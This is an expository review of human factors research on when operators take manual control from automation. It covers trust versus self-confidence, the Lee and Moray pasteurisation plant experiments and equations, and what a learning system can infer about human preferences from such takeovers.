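# Trust, self-confidence and the decision to take manual control: models, evidence, and what takeovers tell a learning system

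## Supervising automation and choosing when to step in

Many systems, including autopilots, chemical plants, power stations and ships' navigation systems, run by themselves most of the time while a person watches and can step in. The person's main decision is whether to leave the automatic controller running or switch to manual control. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people and equipment work together, have studied that decision for more than forty years. Since the early 1990s, their usual explanation has been that people take over when their confidence in their own skill exceeds their trust in the machine.

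Edward Frederick, an operator at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, had to decide whether to override an automatic safety system shortly after four in the morning on March 28, 1979. A relief valve had stuck open and the reactor was losing cooling water, but a light in the control room had led the operators to think the valve had closed. Two minutes into the accident, the pressure in the cooling system dropped sharply and two large emergency pumps came on automatically, adding about 1,000 gallons a minute. Frederick saw that the water level was rising in the pressurizer, a tank attached to the cooling system. He had been trained to keep the system from filling completely, because a full system makes the pressure hard to control. He concluded that the pumps were adding too much water. About two and a half minutes after they started, he shut one off and cut the other to less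 than 100 gallons a minute.

The automatic response was correct. The level in the tank was a poor guide to how much water the reactor held, because within minutes water was boiling and the steam was pushing more water up into the tank. The reading therefore kept rising while the reactor core was running dry. If the operators had left the pumps on, the accident would have been a minor inconvenience for the company that ran the plant.

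### The supervisor's job

In what human factors researchers call supervisory control, automation runs a process while a person monitors it and may step in. The term comes from an analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and leaves the details to them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a 1983 workshop of nine experts, defines the term strictly. The person sets the starting conditions, makes occasional adjustments and receives information from a computer. The computer itself closes the control loop: it reads its sensors, acts on the process and reads the sensors again without waiting for the person.

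On their account, the supervisor's work is a cycle of five steps: plan what the machine should do, instruct it, monitor it, intervene if necessary, and learn from the result to plan better. A takeover, which papers on machine learning usually call an intervention, is the operator's switch from automatic to manual control during the fourth step. It can be as simple as a lift operator overriding the automatic controller by pressing the button to open the doors after seeing a passenger about to step in as they close.

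One reason for keeping a human supervisor was the belief, which Sheridan and Hennessy reported as common at the time, that a person controls most complex processes far better than any computer once events leave the routine. Part of their explanation was that engineers could not quantify good control in such situations. Bainbridge (1983) found it ironic that a designer may automate a process because they consider the operator unreliable and inefficient, yet still expect the same operator to take over when conditions become abnormal.

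Sheridan and Hennessy note that nobody supervising a complex, semi-autonomous system can be aware of everything happening in it. Operators therefore have to judge the machine without being able to check everything they need to know, and most of the research since has used the word "trust" for what they rely on instead.

### Trust is an attitude, reliance a behaviour

In *Trust in automation*, a review that later work often takes as its starting point, Lee and See (2004) define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable to it. The agent can be a machine or a person. Trust depends on the goal, so a pilot can trust an autopilot to hold altitude but not to land. Uncertainty and vulnerability matter because an operator who could check everything the machine did, and had nothing at stake, would not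 need to trust it.

The most widely cited definition of trust at the time, from the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), was a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. Some authors go further and identify trust with the act of depending on another. Lee and See reject both definitions, using a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. In this chain, trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour of leaving the automation in control.

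The distinction between trust and use matters because an operator's trust can't be inferred just from whether the controller is on. An operator may trust a controller completely but not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because setting it up would take more effort than it saves. An operator with too much else to do may leave a controller running despite doubting it, and another may switch off a good one for a while to learn how the process behaves.

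Experimenters try to measure trust and reliance separately, by asking operators to rate their trust on a numerical scale and recording which mode of control they use. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023) reports that trust and reliance generally rise and fall together, but that the strength of the link between people's ratings and their actions varies widely.

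Self-confidence, the operator's estimate of their own ability to do the task manually, is one factor that can make reliance on automation differ from trust in it. Someone still has to do the task when the automation is off, so an operator who distrusts the automation but trusts their own ability even less has a reason to leave it on.

### From trust in people to trust in machines

The idea that trust governs the use of machines goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who suggested in 1975 that trust might work between people and automation much as it does between people. Sheridan and Hennessy gave the idea a few pages in the 1984 workshop report. They wrote that how trustworthy the system seems determines the operator's behaviour, whatever its actual trustworthiness, and that past some point of doubt the operator will prefer to do the task personally.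 They also divided trust into whether the operator can predict the consequences of an action and whether those consequences are desirable.

Muir (1994) turned the suggestion into a theory by taking accounts of trust between people and applying them to machines. From the sociologist Bernard Barber came three expectations. Applied to a pump controller, they come out roughly like this: the operator expects the plant to go on obeying the same physical laws and the people around it the same moral ones (persistence); expects the controller to regulate the flow well (technically competent performance); and expects its design to serve the operator's interests where the operator cannot check (fiduciary responsibility). In the simplest version trust is the sum of the three. Muir also proposed a regression model, which Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues set out, and which in shortened notation reads

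T = B₀ + B₁P + B₂C + B₃F + B₄PC + B₅PF + B₆CF + B₇PCF

Here T is trust; P, C and F are the operator's expectations of persistence, competence and fiduciary responsibility; and the B's are weights to estimate from data. The product terms let one expectation change the effect of another. For example, if B₆ is large and B₃ is small, an operator's faith in the designers' intentions adds little until the controller also looks competent.

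Rempel, Holmes and Zanna (1985) described trust between partners in close personal relationships as resting first on predictability, later on dependability and finally on faith. Muir drew on their work and expected trust in machines to mature in the same order.

Muir and Neville Moray then tested the theory in two experiments that put operators in charge of a simulated industrial process, described in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996). Operators' ratings of trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even if it had no effect on the system's overall performance. Operators used the automation they trusted and watched it less, but preferred to do the job by hand when they distrusted it.

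The experiments did not show the predicted sequence. According to Lee and See, faith mattered early, followed by dependability and then predictability. They attribute this to operators usually starting with a written description of a machine's purpose but no record of its performance, so they can rely only on faith in that purpose. That seems right, and it means the order of the stages depends on which information operators get first.

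A machine has only the intentions its designers had for it and does not care what the operator thinks of it, which are deeper reasons to be careful with the analogy. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a fellow operator but was actually the same controller. Trust was more closely related to the decision to delegate when people thought they were dealing with a machine. When they thought they were dealing with a person, they also delegated more if they believed others saw them as untrustworthy. A possible reason is that people share responsibility with a colleague but keep all of it when they delegate to a machine.

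Muir's theory addresses operators' trust in the machine but not their confidence in themselves. The dissertation *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* examined the two together in four experiments. Lee and Moray (1994) found that operators tended to use manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust was low.

### Being wrong about the machine, and about oneself

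Trust and self-confidence are judgements about capability, which is how well the automation or the operator actually performs. Calibration is how closely the judgement matches the capability. Lee and See plot trust against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, is too high above it (overtrust) and is too low below it (distrust). Trust can also be too coarse, so that a large change in the automation's capability changes the operator's trust only slightly. It can also be too general, so that the operator has one opinion of the whole system when some of its modes work well and others badly.

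Self-confidence can also be too high or too low. In a study by Liu, Fuld and Wickens (1993), which Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automatic system that was modelled on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. Sheridan and Hennessy cite a 1982 study in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm despite readily available evidence that they could do it better and faster themselves.

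The choice to take over depends on how operators rate the automation against their own skill, so judging only one of them accurately is not enough. Suppose a controller keeps a process within its limits on 80 runs out of 100, and the operator, working by hand, manages 60. An operator who rates the controller at 80 and their own skill at 90 will take over and do worse, even though their trust in the controller is accurate. If they instead rate the controller at 50 and their own skill at 30, they will correctly leave the controller on, although both estimates are 30 runs too low.

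Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied the standard terms for the resulting failures. Misuse is overreliance on automation, while disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They also use the term abuse for when designers and managers automate a function without regard for the effect on the people who must work with it. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills that lost part of the benefit of automatic controllers because some operators rejected them.

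False alarms are a common cause of disuse, according to Parasuraman and Riley. They can far outnumber real alarms when danger is rare. If a dangerous condition is present at one check in 1,000, and an alarm never misses it but also sounds at one safe check in 100, then over 100,000 checks the alarm will sound about 100 times for a real danger and about 1,000 times for nothing. Operators who learn to ignore it are right that most of its alarms are false, but they will still miss the real dangers.

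### What a takeover tells a machine that learns

The automation discussed so far stayed the same whatever the operator did. A learning system can change in response to takeovers, which raises a problem that early trust researchers did not have to face.

In machine learning, a reward is a number that measures how much the operator wants an outcome. For example, a plant might score one point for each litre of juice it pasteurises and lose fifty for each litre it scorches. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state of the process, or the probability of each action. The value of an action, usually written Q, is the total future reward expected from taking it in a given state. Opening a valve wide may earn a few points now but still have a low Q if it makes scorching likely a minute later.

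Designers often cannot write down the right reward, for much the same reason that Sheridan and Hennessy gave for why people stayed in the control room. An attractive alternative is to let the system infer the reward from what people do. A takeover looks like strong evidence, because someone cared enough to step in.

An operator may take manual control for several reasons. Suppose the controller in the juice plant starts to raise the flow and the operator switches to manual. The operator may prefer less juice and a wider margin of safety. Or the operator may want exactly the output the controller was aiming for, but doubt that it could get there without scorching the juice. Or the operator may expect the controller to do tolerably well, but feel sure of doing better by hand. Only the first reason calls for a different reward. The other two are beliefs about competence, and either may be mistaken.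 The operator makes the same switch in all three cases.

The first question is when people who supervise automation take control, and how well trust and self-confidence predict it. The second is what a system that learns from those takeovers can safely conclude about what the people wanted. Frederick wanted the reactor to stay intact, as did the engineers who installed the emergency pumps. A learning system that treated his decision as a direct statement of his wishes would have wrongly concluded that operators prefer less cooling water when a reactor is running out of it.

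## The pasteurisation plant experiments and the rule they produced

The idea that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves came from experiments on a computer-simulated pasteurisation plant. Muir used the first version, which heated milk, as a doctoral student in Moray's research group in Toronto. John Lee, whose dissertation Moray supervised at the University of Illinois, later used a version that heated orange juice. In both versions, operators ran the plant for hours and could choose whether to leave the automation on.

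### The plant and its faults

The operator of the juice plant controls a steam pump, a heater and a feedstock pump, which sets how fast raw juice flows. Each can run automatically or by hand. The goal is to pasteurise as much juice as possible. Pumping faster helps only if the heating keeps up, because juice that is too cool has to go through again, and juice that gets too hot burns. Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, describe a later version of the plant, with time lags and realistic equations for heat transfer. An operator who turns up the steam has to wait to see the effect, and an impatient one can easily turn it up again too soon.

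The experimenters also introduced faults, which made the plant deliver something other than the setting. Faults in Lee and Moray's first experiment had four average sizes, 15%, 20%, 30% and 35%, according to *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation* (Raeth and Reising, 1998), a US Air Force report that adapted the work to cockpits. An operator who asked for a flow of 50 during a 20% fault would get roughly 40 or 60, with some random variation.

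The experimenters chose the size and timing of each fault, so they knew how well the equipment was working when an operator took manual control. Investigators of a real plant usually have to reconstruct this afterwards, and may not be able to.

### Trust and use in the milk plant

Muir and Moray's operators could automate only the pump, and they always set the heating by hand. Jieun Lee reprogrammed their plant, and *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) describes how it works. Milk that leaves the heater at between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes to the output vat, hotter milk goes to waste, and cooler milk goes back to the main vat. The pump may deliver the flow the operator requests, 10% more, or an amount that varies at random around the request. The flow-rate display can be correct, or wrong in the same two ways. Crossing the three kinds of pump with the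 three kinds of display gives nine plants.

A pump that always delivers 10% too much does little harm once the operator has noticed, because they can request 91 to get about 100. Muir and Moray's operators lost trust even over harmless errors. This may have been reasonable, since a small visible error was some evidence of bigger hidden ones.

Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003), in *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a literature review for European air traffic management, report that a bad pump display lowered operators' trust in the same pump's controls, which were working well. Operators did not extend this distrust to similar but independent equipment. Kelly and colleagues warn that people may override good decisions by one part of a machine because another part is faulty.

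The operators also watched the automation less when they trusted it. Moray later disputed that this was complacency, and Kelly and colleagues agree with him, because it is rational to check a very reliable machine less often, and even the best schedule of checks will miss some faults.

Operators' trust in the milk plant's automation had a strong positive correlation with their use of it, but a trust rating describes only the automatic option, and operators could also do the job by hand.

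### Adding self-confidence

In Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment on the juice plant, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe it, each operator ran 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial, about every six minutes. Trust depended on whether there was a fault and on how efficiently the plant was running, measured as total output divided by total input.

Lee and Moray analysed how operators changed their strategies in response to faults, and proposed that the decision to take manual control depends on both trust in the controllers and confidence in one's own manual control. Trust alone did not explain who switched. Suppose a fault lowers an operator's trust from 8 to 5. An operator who was already confident of matching the controller now has a good reason to switch, but one who expects to burn half the juice when working by hand should still leave the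 controller on.

John Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, tested that proposal. In the first experiment, which covers much the same ground as the 1992 paper, the effects of a fault on trust spread over several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. In the second, trust and self-confidence together corresponded to how operators divided the work between themselves and the three controllers. The third repeated the second under different fault conditions, and the same kind of model still described what operators did.

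The fourth experiment examined which information operators used to run the plant. They monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, which agrees with Muir and Moray's result. John Lee also calculated how likely operators were to look at one part of the plant after looking at another, and found that certain patterns were associated with poor performance.

### The rule as an equation

Lee and Moray published their equation for the use of automation in 1994. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, reproduce it and call the idea behind it, that people take over when their self-confidence exceeds their trust, the "confidence vs. trust" hypothesis. In shortened notation, the equation is

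U(t) = φ·U(t − 1) + A₁·[T(t) − SC(t)] + A₂·B + a(t)

U(t) is the percentage of trial t that the operator spends in automatic control, and U(t − 1) is the percentage for the previous trial. The constant φ (phi) sets how much of the previous trial's use carries over. Lee and Moray looked back only one trial because, as Moray told Raeth and Reising, they had tried adding earlier trials and the model fitted their data no better. Earlier trials still have an indirect influence, because the last trial's use depended partly on the use before that. If φ is 0.5, the use in one trial has a weight of a half in the next, a quarter in the one after and an eighth in the one after that.

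The second term contains the trust difference, T − SC, the operator's rating of trust minus their rating of self-confidence. Each point of difference adds A₁ percentage points of use. Trust and self-confidence share this weight, so one more point of trust has the same effect as one point less of self-confidence. Raeth and Reising point out that this is an assumption and may not always hold. The shared weight also means that the equation treats an operator who rates both at 9 the same as one who rates both at 2, although the two might feel very differently about being in charge of a plant.

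B is the operator's individual bias, since some people lean towards one mode whatever their ratings are, and A₂ is its weight. Williams and colleagues describe B as a bias towards manual operation, while Raeth and Reising describe it as acceptance of automation in general. The equation works with either description if A₂ is negative for the first and positive for the second. In the third experiment of John Lee's dissertation, the biases found in the analysis corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation, so B seems to reflect something real about the person. The last term, a(t), covers random fluctuations.

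The equation's results depend heavily on its weights. Raeth and Reising used the equation in a simulated bombing mission and assumed that self-confidence falls as danger rises. They gave an experienced pilot a weight of 0.80 on the trust difference and an inexperienced one a weight of 0.33, with most of the remaining weight on general attitude. During the second equipment failure, the simulated experienced pilot left 14% of the workload to the automation and the inexperienced one left 34%. No real pilots flew the mission, and Raeth and Reising chose the weights themselves, so the figures show only how the equation behaves.

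### Two operators with the same trust

Anna and Ben are invented operators who both rate their trust in the feedstock pump's controller at 7 out of 10. Anna has burned a lot of juice while working by hand and rates her self-confidence at 4. Ben rates his at 9. The trust difference is +3 for Anna and −2 for Ben, so the rule predicts that Anna will leave the controller on and Ben will take over.

To apply the equation to Anna and Ben, suppose that φ is 0.5, A₁ is 10, the bias term adds 25 points for each of them, and there is no noise. Suppose also that both used the controller for half of the previous trial. Anna's predicted use is 0.5 × 50 + 10 × 3 + 25 = 80%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 50 − 10 × 2 + 25 = 30%. If their ratings stay the same, Anna's predicted use rises to 95% on the next trial and Ben's falls to 20%. A researcher who asked only about trust would have no reason to expect a difference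 between them.

On the third trial, the equation gives Ben 15% and Anna an impossible 102.5%. Nothing in a linear equation keeps its results between 0% and 100%. The equation also predicts many values in the middle, such as Anna's 80%, but the plant's operators seldom split their time like that.

### Nearly all or nothing

Gao and Lee examined data from a later study in which 24 people ran the juice plant for 38 trials of four minutes each. Within a trial, people spent either nearly all of their time in automatic control or nearly none. Every trial started in automatic, so anyone who spent almost no time in it must have switched almost immediately. This suggests that operators had often decided which mode to use before the trial began.

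Jieun Lee's figures for the milk plant show the same pattern. In the plant with no errors, operators kept the pump in automatic 64% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 46 percentage points. If every run had been either completely automatic or completely manual, the standard deviation would have been about 48, which is close to the largest value possible with that average. The 64% average therefore means that roughly two runs in three were automatic, not that a typical operator shared the work with the controller.

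For choices like these, it makes more sense to predict the probability that an operator will be in automatic control. The usual tool is a logit curve, which has the shape of a stretched S:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − SC − c)))

Here p is the probability of automatic control, c is the trust difference at which the two modes are equally likely, and k sets how steeply the curve rises there. The name comes from the logit, the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p), which increases linearly with the trust difference. The probability always stays between 0 and 1.

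We would expect an S-shaped curve if each operator switches at some threshold and the thresholds vary a little between people and from one moment to the next. When trust is far above self-confidence, almost everyone is well past their threshold, so losing a point of trust changes few decisions. The same is true when self-confidence is far above trust. Near the middle of the curve, many operators are close to their threshold, and a one-point change can make them switch.

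If k is 1 and c is 0, the curve gives Anna a 95% chance of being in automatic control and Ben a 12% chance. If a fault then takes two points off each one's trust, Anna's trust difference falls to +1 and her chance to 73%, while Ben's trust difference falls to −4 and his chance to 2%. The same loss of trust lowers Anna's probability by 22 percentage points and Ben's by only 10, because he was already likely to be working by hand.

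### What the good fit measures

In John Lee's second experiment, the equation accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used a controller, depending on which of the three controllers it was. Variance measures how far values spread around their average.

These are high figures for a model of human behaviour, but they describe the whole equation, which includes past use and individual bias as well as the trust difference. Past use alone can predict well. If an operator leaves the controller on for ten trials and then runs the next ten by hand, a forecaster who knows nothing about the operator's trust and always predicts the same as last time will be right on 18 of the 19 trials after the first, missing only the takeover. That accounts for 79% of the variance, which is well inside John Lee's range.

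The bias term helps in a similar way. If one operator nearly always works by hand and another hardly ever does, a separate number for each person will capture most of the difference between them, whatever the reason for it. John Lee identified the biases from the same data he used the equation to explain, so a researcher would have to find a new operator's bias before predicting what that person would do.

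Kelly and colleagues call the equation highly predictive and say it gives the probability that operators will intervene. That description is generous, because a model can closely follow long stretches of unchanged behaviour and still predict poorly when someone will switch. One could test how much the trust difference contributes by fitting the equation with and without it and comparing the results, preferably on the trials where operators changed modes.

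There is separate evidence that the difference between trust and self-confidence helps predict the use of automatic control. According to Williams and colleagues, Lee and Moray included the difference in the equation because it correlated strongly with that use. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, also found a link between the two in three experiments on other tasks.

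The time scale is another limit. John Lee told Raeth and Reising that his model of trust came from a process with six-minute intervals. Victor Riley, who ran his own experiments on automation use, warned them that decisions in military flying come much faster and are less separate from one another. Frederick's decision at Three Mile Island took less time than a single trial of the juice plant, and it had no rating before it and no previous trial to look back on.

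### Running the milk plant again

Muir and Moray found that faith was the best predictor of overall trust at first, and predictability was the best at the end. Twenty-five years later, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that dependability was the best predictor throughout. Their operators also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike Muir and Moray's.

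In her 2020 dissertation, Jieun Lee, that paper's first author, gives detailed figures for a replication. Twelve male students in Japan took part, and she analysed nine because the other three let the plant crash. She compared ratings at four points, beginning just after the students first used the automatic pump. Dependability alone accounted for 86% to 92% of the variance in overall trust at each point, and faith for 26% to 69%.

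The wording may explain part of this. The dependability question asked to what extent the operator could count on the pump to do its job, which is hard to distinguish from asking whether they trusted it. But Jieun Lee translated the questions from Muir and Moray's own questionnaire, so the wording can't easily explain why the two experiments disagree. She suggests that people have changed, since automation was much less familiar in the 1980s. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were so few participants, or to culture, because the experiments were run in different countries and languages.

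The result also weakens Lee and See's explanation that faith came first because operators started with only a written description. Jieun Lee's students also started with a detailed manual. Before the first rating, they had practised running the pump by hand and had tried the automatic mode, and perhaps that was enough experience for them to judge whether they could count on the automatic mode.

Her figures for use give weaker support for predicting takeovers from trust. Across 324 runs, trust correlated at 0.31 with time in automatic control, so trust alone accounted for about a tenth of the variance. A randomly varying error in the display lowered average trust from 83 to 75 on a scale of 100. Yet average use stayed between 60% and 68% in all nine plants, with no sign that operators abandoned automatic control of the pump when its display was unreliable.

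The reason is that most of these operators had settled on a mode. Three of the nine ran the plant only by hand, and another three used only the automatic pump. Much of the link between trust and use must therefore have come from differences between people, and very little from anyone losing trust and switching. Those who always used the automatic pump rated their trust higher than those who never did, but with three people in each group the difference was far from statistically significant. This experiment's questionnaire had no question about self-confidence, so we can't tell whether the three who stayed on manual distrusted the pump or thought, like Ben, that they could do better.

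## How trust and self-confidence change and trigger a switch

Most of Jieun Lee's students kept to one mode whatever happened to their trust, so a model of takeovers needs one part for how events change an operator's trust and self-confidence, and another for how large a change it takes before the operator acts. Lee and Moray published an equation for the first part in 1992, but it covered only trust. In 2006, Gao and Lee simulated an operator with both parts. Their model suggests that people who have stopped using a machine can keep distrusting it long after its faults are gone.

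### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray began with an ordinary regression, which predicted trust from the current trial's efficiency and faults. Such a model has no memory. It gives the same trust to an operator who has just sat through five bad trials as to one who has seen only good ones, as long as the current trial is the same for both. They then used time-series analysis to develop what they called a "trust transfer function", which takes the previous trial into account. With E for efficiency, the equation that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues reproduce is

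T(t) = φ₁·T(t − 1) + A₁·[E(t) + φ₂·E(t − 1)] + A₂·[F(t) + φ₃·F(t − 1)] + a(t)

T(t) is trust at trial t, F(t) is the fault, and a(t) is random noise. A₁ and A₂ are the weights on efficiency and faults, and A₂ is negative if faults lower trust. φ₁ sets how much of the previous trial's trust carries over, while φ₂ and φ₃ adjust for the previous trial's efficiency and fault. Lee and Moray used some of the same letters in their equation for the use of automation, but the values in the two equations are separate.

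A fault lowers trust through the fault term even if it wastes no juice, which fits Muir and Moray's finding that operators lost trust over harmless errors. A fault that wastes juice also lowers trust through the efficiency term.

The carry-over from trial to trial produces inertia, the tendency of trust to lag behind changes in how well the automation works. Leaving out the other terms for now, suppose an operator's trust settles at 8 out of 10 when the automation works well, φ₁ is 0.5, and a fault lowers trust by 2 points on the trial when it appears. If the fault lasts for one trial, trust drops to 6 and then climbs to 7, 7.5 and 7.75, so the operator is still slightly wary three trials after the fault has gone. If the fault stays, trust falls to 6, 5, 4.5 and 4.25 and levels off near 4, about twice as far below 8 as on the first trial.

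φ₃ can speed up the recovery or slow it down. With φ₃ at −0.25, trust is back to 7.5 on the trial after a brief fault. With φ₃ at +0.25, it is only 6.5.

Some inertia in trust is sensible. One bad trial is weak evidence about a machine, and an operator whose trust changed sharply with every trial would keep switching modes. But inertia also makes the operator slow to react when the machine really has changed.

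Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that Lee and Moray did not explain why trust should be a weighted sum of these quantities or test whether it is. They also point out that anyone using the equation elsewhere must first decide what counts as performance and as a fault. People could reasonably disagree about both in a cockpit or a car.

### What moves trust, and what moves self-confidence

Later work has confirmed the general pattern of loss and recovery of trust. In automated driving, for example, Kraus (2019) found in *The more you know* that trust fell after malfunctions and recovered while the system ran without errors.

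The equation leaves out some regularities. It gives all faults of the same size the same effect, but Madhavan and colleagues (2006, cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues) found that people lost more trust when automation failed on easy tasks than when it failed on difficult ones. This makes sense if people assume that tasks that are hard for them are also hard for a machine, which is often wrong. Failures also generally lower trust faster than successes rebuild it, according to the literature reviewed in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024).

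Evidence on self-confidence is thinner and less consistent. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) had people manage faults in a simulation based on a real heat exchanger. People with more reliable automation trusted it more, but Rittenberg and colleagues report that self-confidence was unrelated to the automation's reliability. This would be expected if people base their trust on how well the automation performs and their self-confidence on how well they perform themselves.

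De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003) found that in a route-planning task, errors by the automatic planner lowered people's trust in it, and errors in planning by hand lowered their self-confidence.

Other experiments suggest that the two beliefs are linked. Rittenberg and colleagues cite Wiegmann and colleagues (2001), who found that self-confidence rose and fell with the automation's reliability, and Chong and colleagues (2022), who found that self-confidence could fall when reliability fell. This may be because people can't always tell whether they are judging the aid's work or their own. Someone who follows an aid's advice and gets a bad result may blame the aid or blame themselves for listening to it.

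Practice can also raise self-confidence. In the data that Gao and Lee analysed, operators' self-confidence fell only slightly when a fault affected manual control, but rose considerably when they worked by hand during faults in the automation. Coping well with a takeover can therefore give an operator more reason to take over again. Making the job harder doesn't necessarily lower self-confidence, which was the same in the easier and harder versions of Patton's warehouse task.

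### An aid that got better while trust fell

In most of this research, the automation got worse, or broke down and recovered. Rittenberg and colleagues also tested automation that gradually improved, as a learning system should.

Participants judged whether a picture of blue and orange squares was mostly blue or mostly orange. The split was only 51 to 49, and the picture stayed on the screen for 1.2 seconds. Before each picture, an automatic aid recommended an answer. There were 300 trials in six blocks of 50. For 53 people, the aid started at 50% correct, which is chance level, and improved by 10 percentage points per block until it was perfect. For 45 others, it started perfect and declined to 50%. Everyone rated their trust and self-confidence from 0 to 100 after every ten trials, and nobody received direct feedback on whether they or the aid had been right.

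Trust fell in both groups. In the group with the declining aid, trust stayed level for a while before it dropped, as expected if trust has inertia. In the group with the improving aid, trust fell steadily. Yet people in this group became more accurate as the aid improved, so they were probably still taking its advice at least sometimes. Ratings of self-confidence didn't differ significantly between the groups.

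A second experiment gave 49 new people an aid whose reliability started at 70%, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. This time trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using automation only once it is sufficiently reliable, and suggest about 70% as a guide. Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues also found that trust rose when accuracy was above about 70% and fell when it was below.

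I would be wary of treating 70% as a general threshold, because an aid's value depends on how well people do without it. Someone who is right 55% of the time can gain from an aid that is right 65% of the time. The comparison between the two improving aids is also limited, because Rittenberg and colleagues recruited the two groups for separate experiments. In the first block, the people with the 70% aid trusted it less than the earlier group had trusted the 50% aid, so the difference in how trust developed may partly reflect who took part.

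In both experiments, trust followed reliability more closely among more confident people, perhaps because they felt better able to assess the aid. Without feedback, the main way to check the aid was to compare its answer with one's own. Someone who is right 60% of the time, and judges each picture independently, will agree with an aid that guesses at random on 50% of trials and with a perfect aid on 60%. For someone who is right 90% of the time, agreement rises from 50% to 90%. The second person is far more likely to notice the improvement, though confident people are not always accurate.

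This complicates the trust difference, T − SC. High self-confidence favors manual control, but it may also make the operator's trust more responsive to what the automation does.

### Decision field theory

None of this explains when a gradual change in trust leads to a sudden change of mode. To explain that, Gao and Lee used decision field theory, which the psychologists Busemeyer and Townsend published in 1993 as a general account of how people make decisions under uncertainty. In the theory, a person's attention moves between the possible outcomes. Each moment of attention shifts their preference slightly towards one option, and they decide when the accumulated preference crosses a threshold.

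Gao and Lee illustrate this with an operator worried about two possible faults, one in the automation and one affecting manual control. Leaving the automation on is worth −500 if the automation is faulty and +500 if manual control is. Taking over is worth +200 if the automation is faulty and −200 if manual control is. If the operator gives 60% of their attention to the automation fault and 40% to the manual one, the automation seems to be worth 0.6 × (−500) + 0.4 × 500 = −100, and manual control 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 200 = +40. The difference of −140 pushes the operator towards taking over. A moment later, the operator may be thinking mainly about the manual fault. If the percentages are reversed, the difference becomes +140 and pushes the operator towards automatic control.

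If d is the average push and ε(n) is the fluctuation at moment n, the preference for automatic control is

P(n) = (1 − s)·P(n − 1) + d + ε(n)

The constant s is the share of the old preference that fades at each step. The operator chooses automatic control when P rises above a threshold θ (theta) and manual control when P drops below −θ. A high threshold makes the decision slower but less dependent on passing thoughts, which is the theory's explanation for why people who decide quickly make more mistakes.

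In the original equation, average preference settles at d/s, so with d = 0.3 and s = 0.5 it ends up at 0.6. One of Gao and Lee's two changes was to multiply d by s. Average preference then settles at d, which reflects the actual difference between the options.

They also needed to link decisions together, because the original theory describes only one. An operator makes many decisions, and each determines what the operator sees next. Someone who takes over learns more about their own skill but may learn nothing more about the automation.

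### From capability to a switch

The extended model follows the chain from belief to behaviour that Lee and See had used to separate trust from reliance. Its inputs are the real capabilities of the automation and the operator, C_A and C_M. The operator doesn't know these directly and has a belief, B, about each. When the operator can observe how a mode performs, the belief moves towards the truth:

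B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₁)·[C(n − 1) − B(n − 1)]

The parameter b₁ describes how clearly the display conveys capability. At b₁ = 1, the operator immediately learns what the capability was at the previous step. At b₁ = 2, each step closes half of the gap between belief and capability, and at b₁ = 10 it closes a tenth. Gao and Lee found that at 100 or more, simulated operators could barely sense gradual changes.

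When the operator can't observe the mode, the belief drifts back to where it began:

B(n) = B(n − 1) + (1/b₀)·[B(0) − B(n − 1)]

Here b₀ sets how long the operator retains what experience has taught them. At b₀ = 1, their belief returns to their first impression in one step. At b₀ = 50, it moves back by a fiftieth of the remaining difference at each step, and at very large b₀ it hardly moves.

Trust then follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control:

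T(n) = (1 − s)·T(n − 1) + s·B_A(n) + ε(n)

SC(n) = (1 − s)·SC(n − 1) + s·B_M(n) + ε(n)

The noise represents everything else that affects trust and self-confidence, such as a lapse of attention. When s is small, both respond slowly to changes in belief. At s = 1 they match the current beliefs apart from the noise, and at s = 0 the current beliefs have no effect on them. Gao and Lee used the same s for both to keep the model simple, although they note that trust and self-confidence may change at different speeds.

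Preference is trust minus self-confidence, P = T − SC. An operator in automatic control takes over when P falls below −θ, and one in manual control returns to automatic when P rises above +θ. Between the two thresholds, the operator stays in the current mode. With θ at 0.27, an operator whose trust and self-confidence are equal could be in either mode, depending on which they used last. Reliance therefore has its own inertia, in addition to the inertia of trust and self-confidence.

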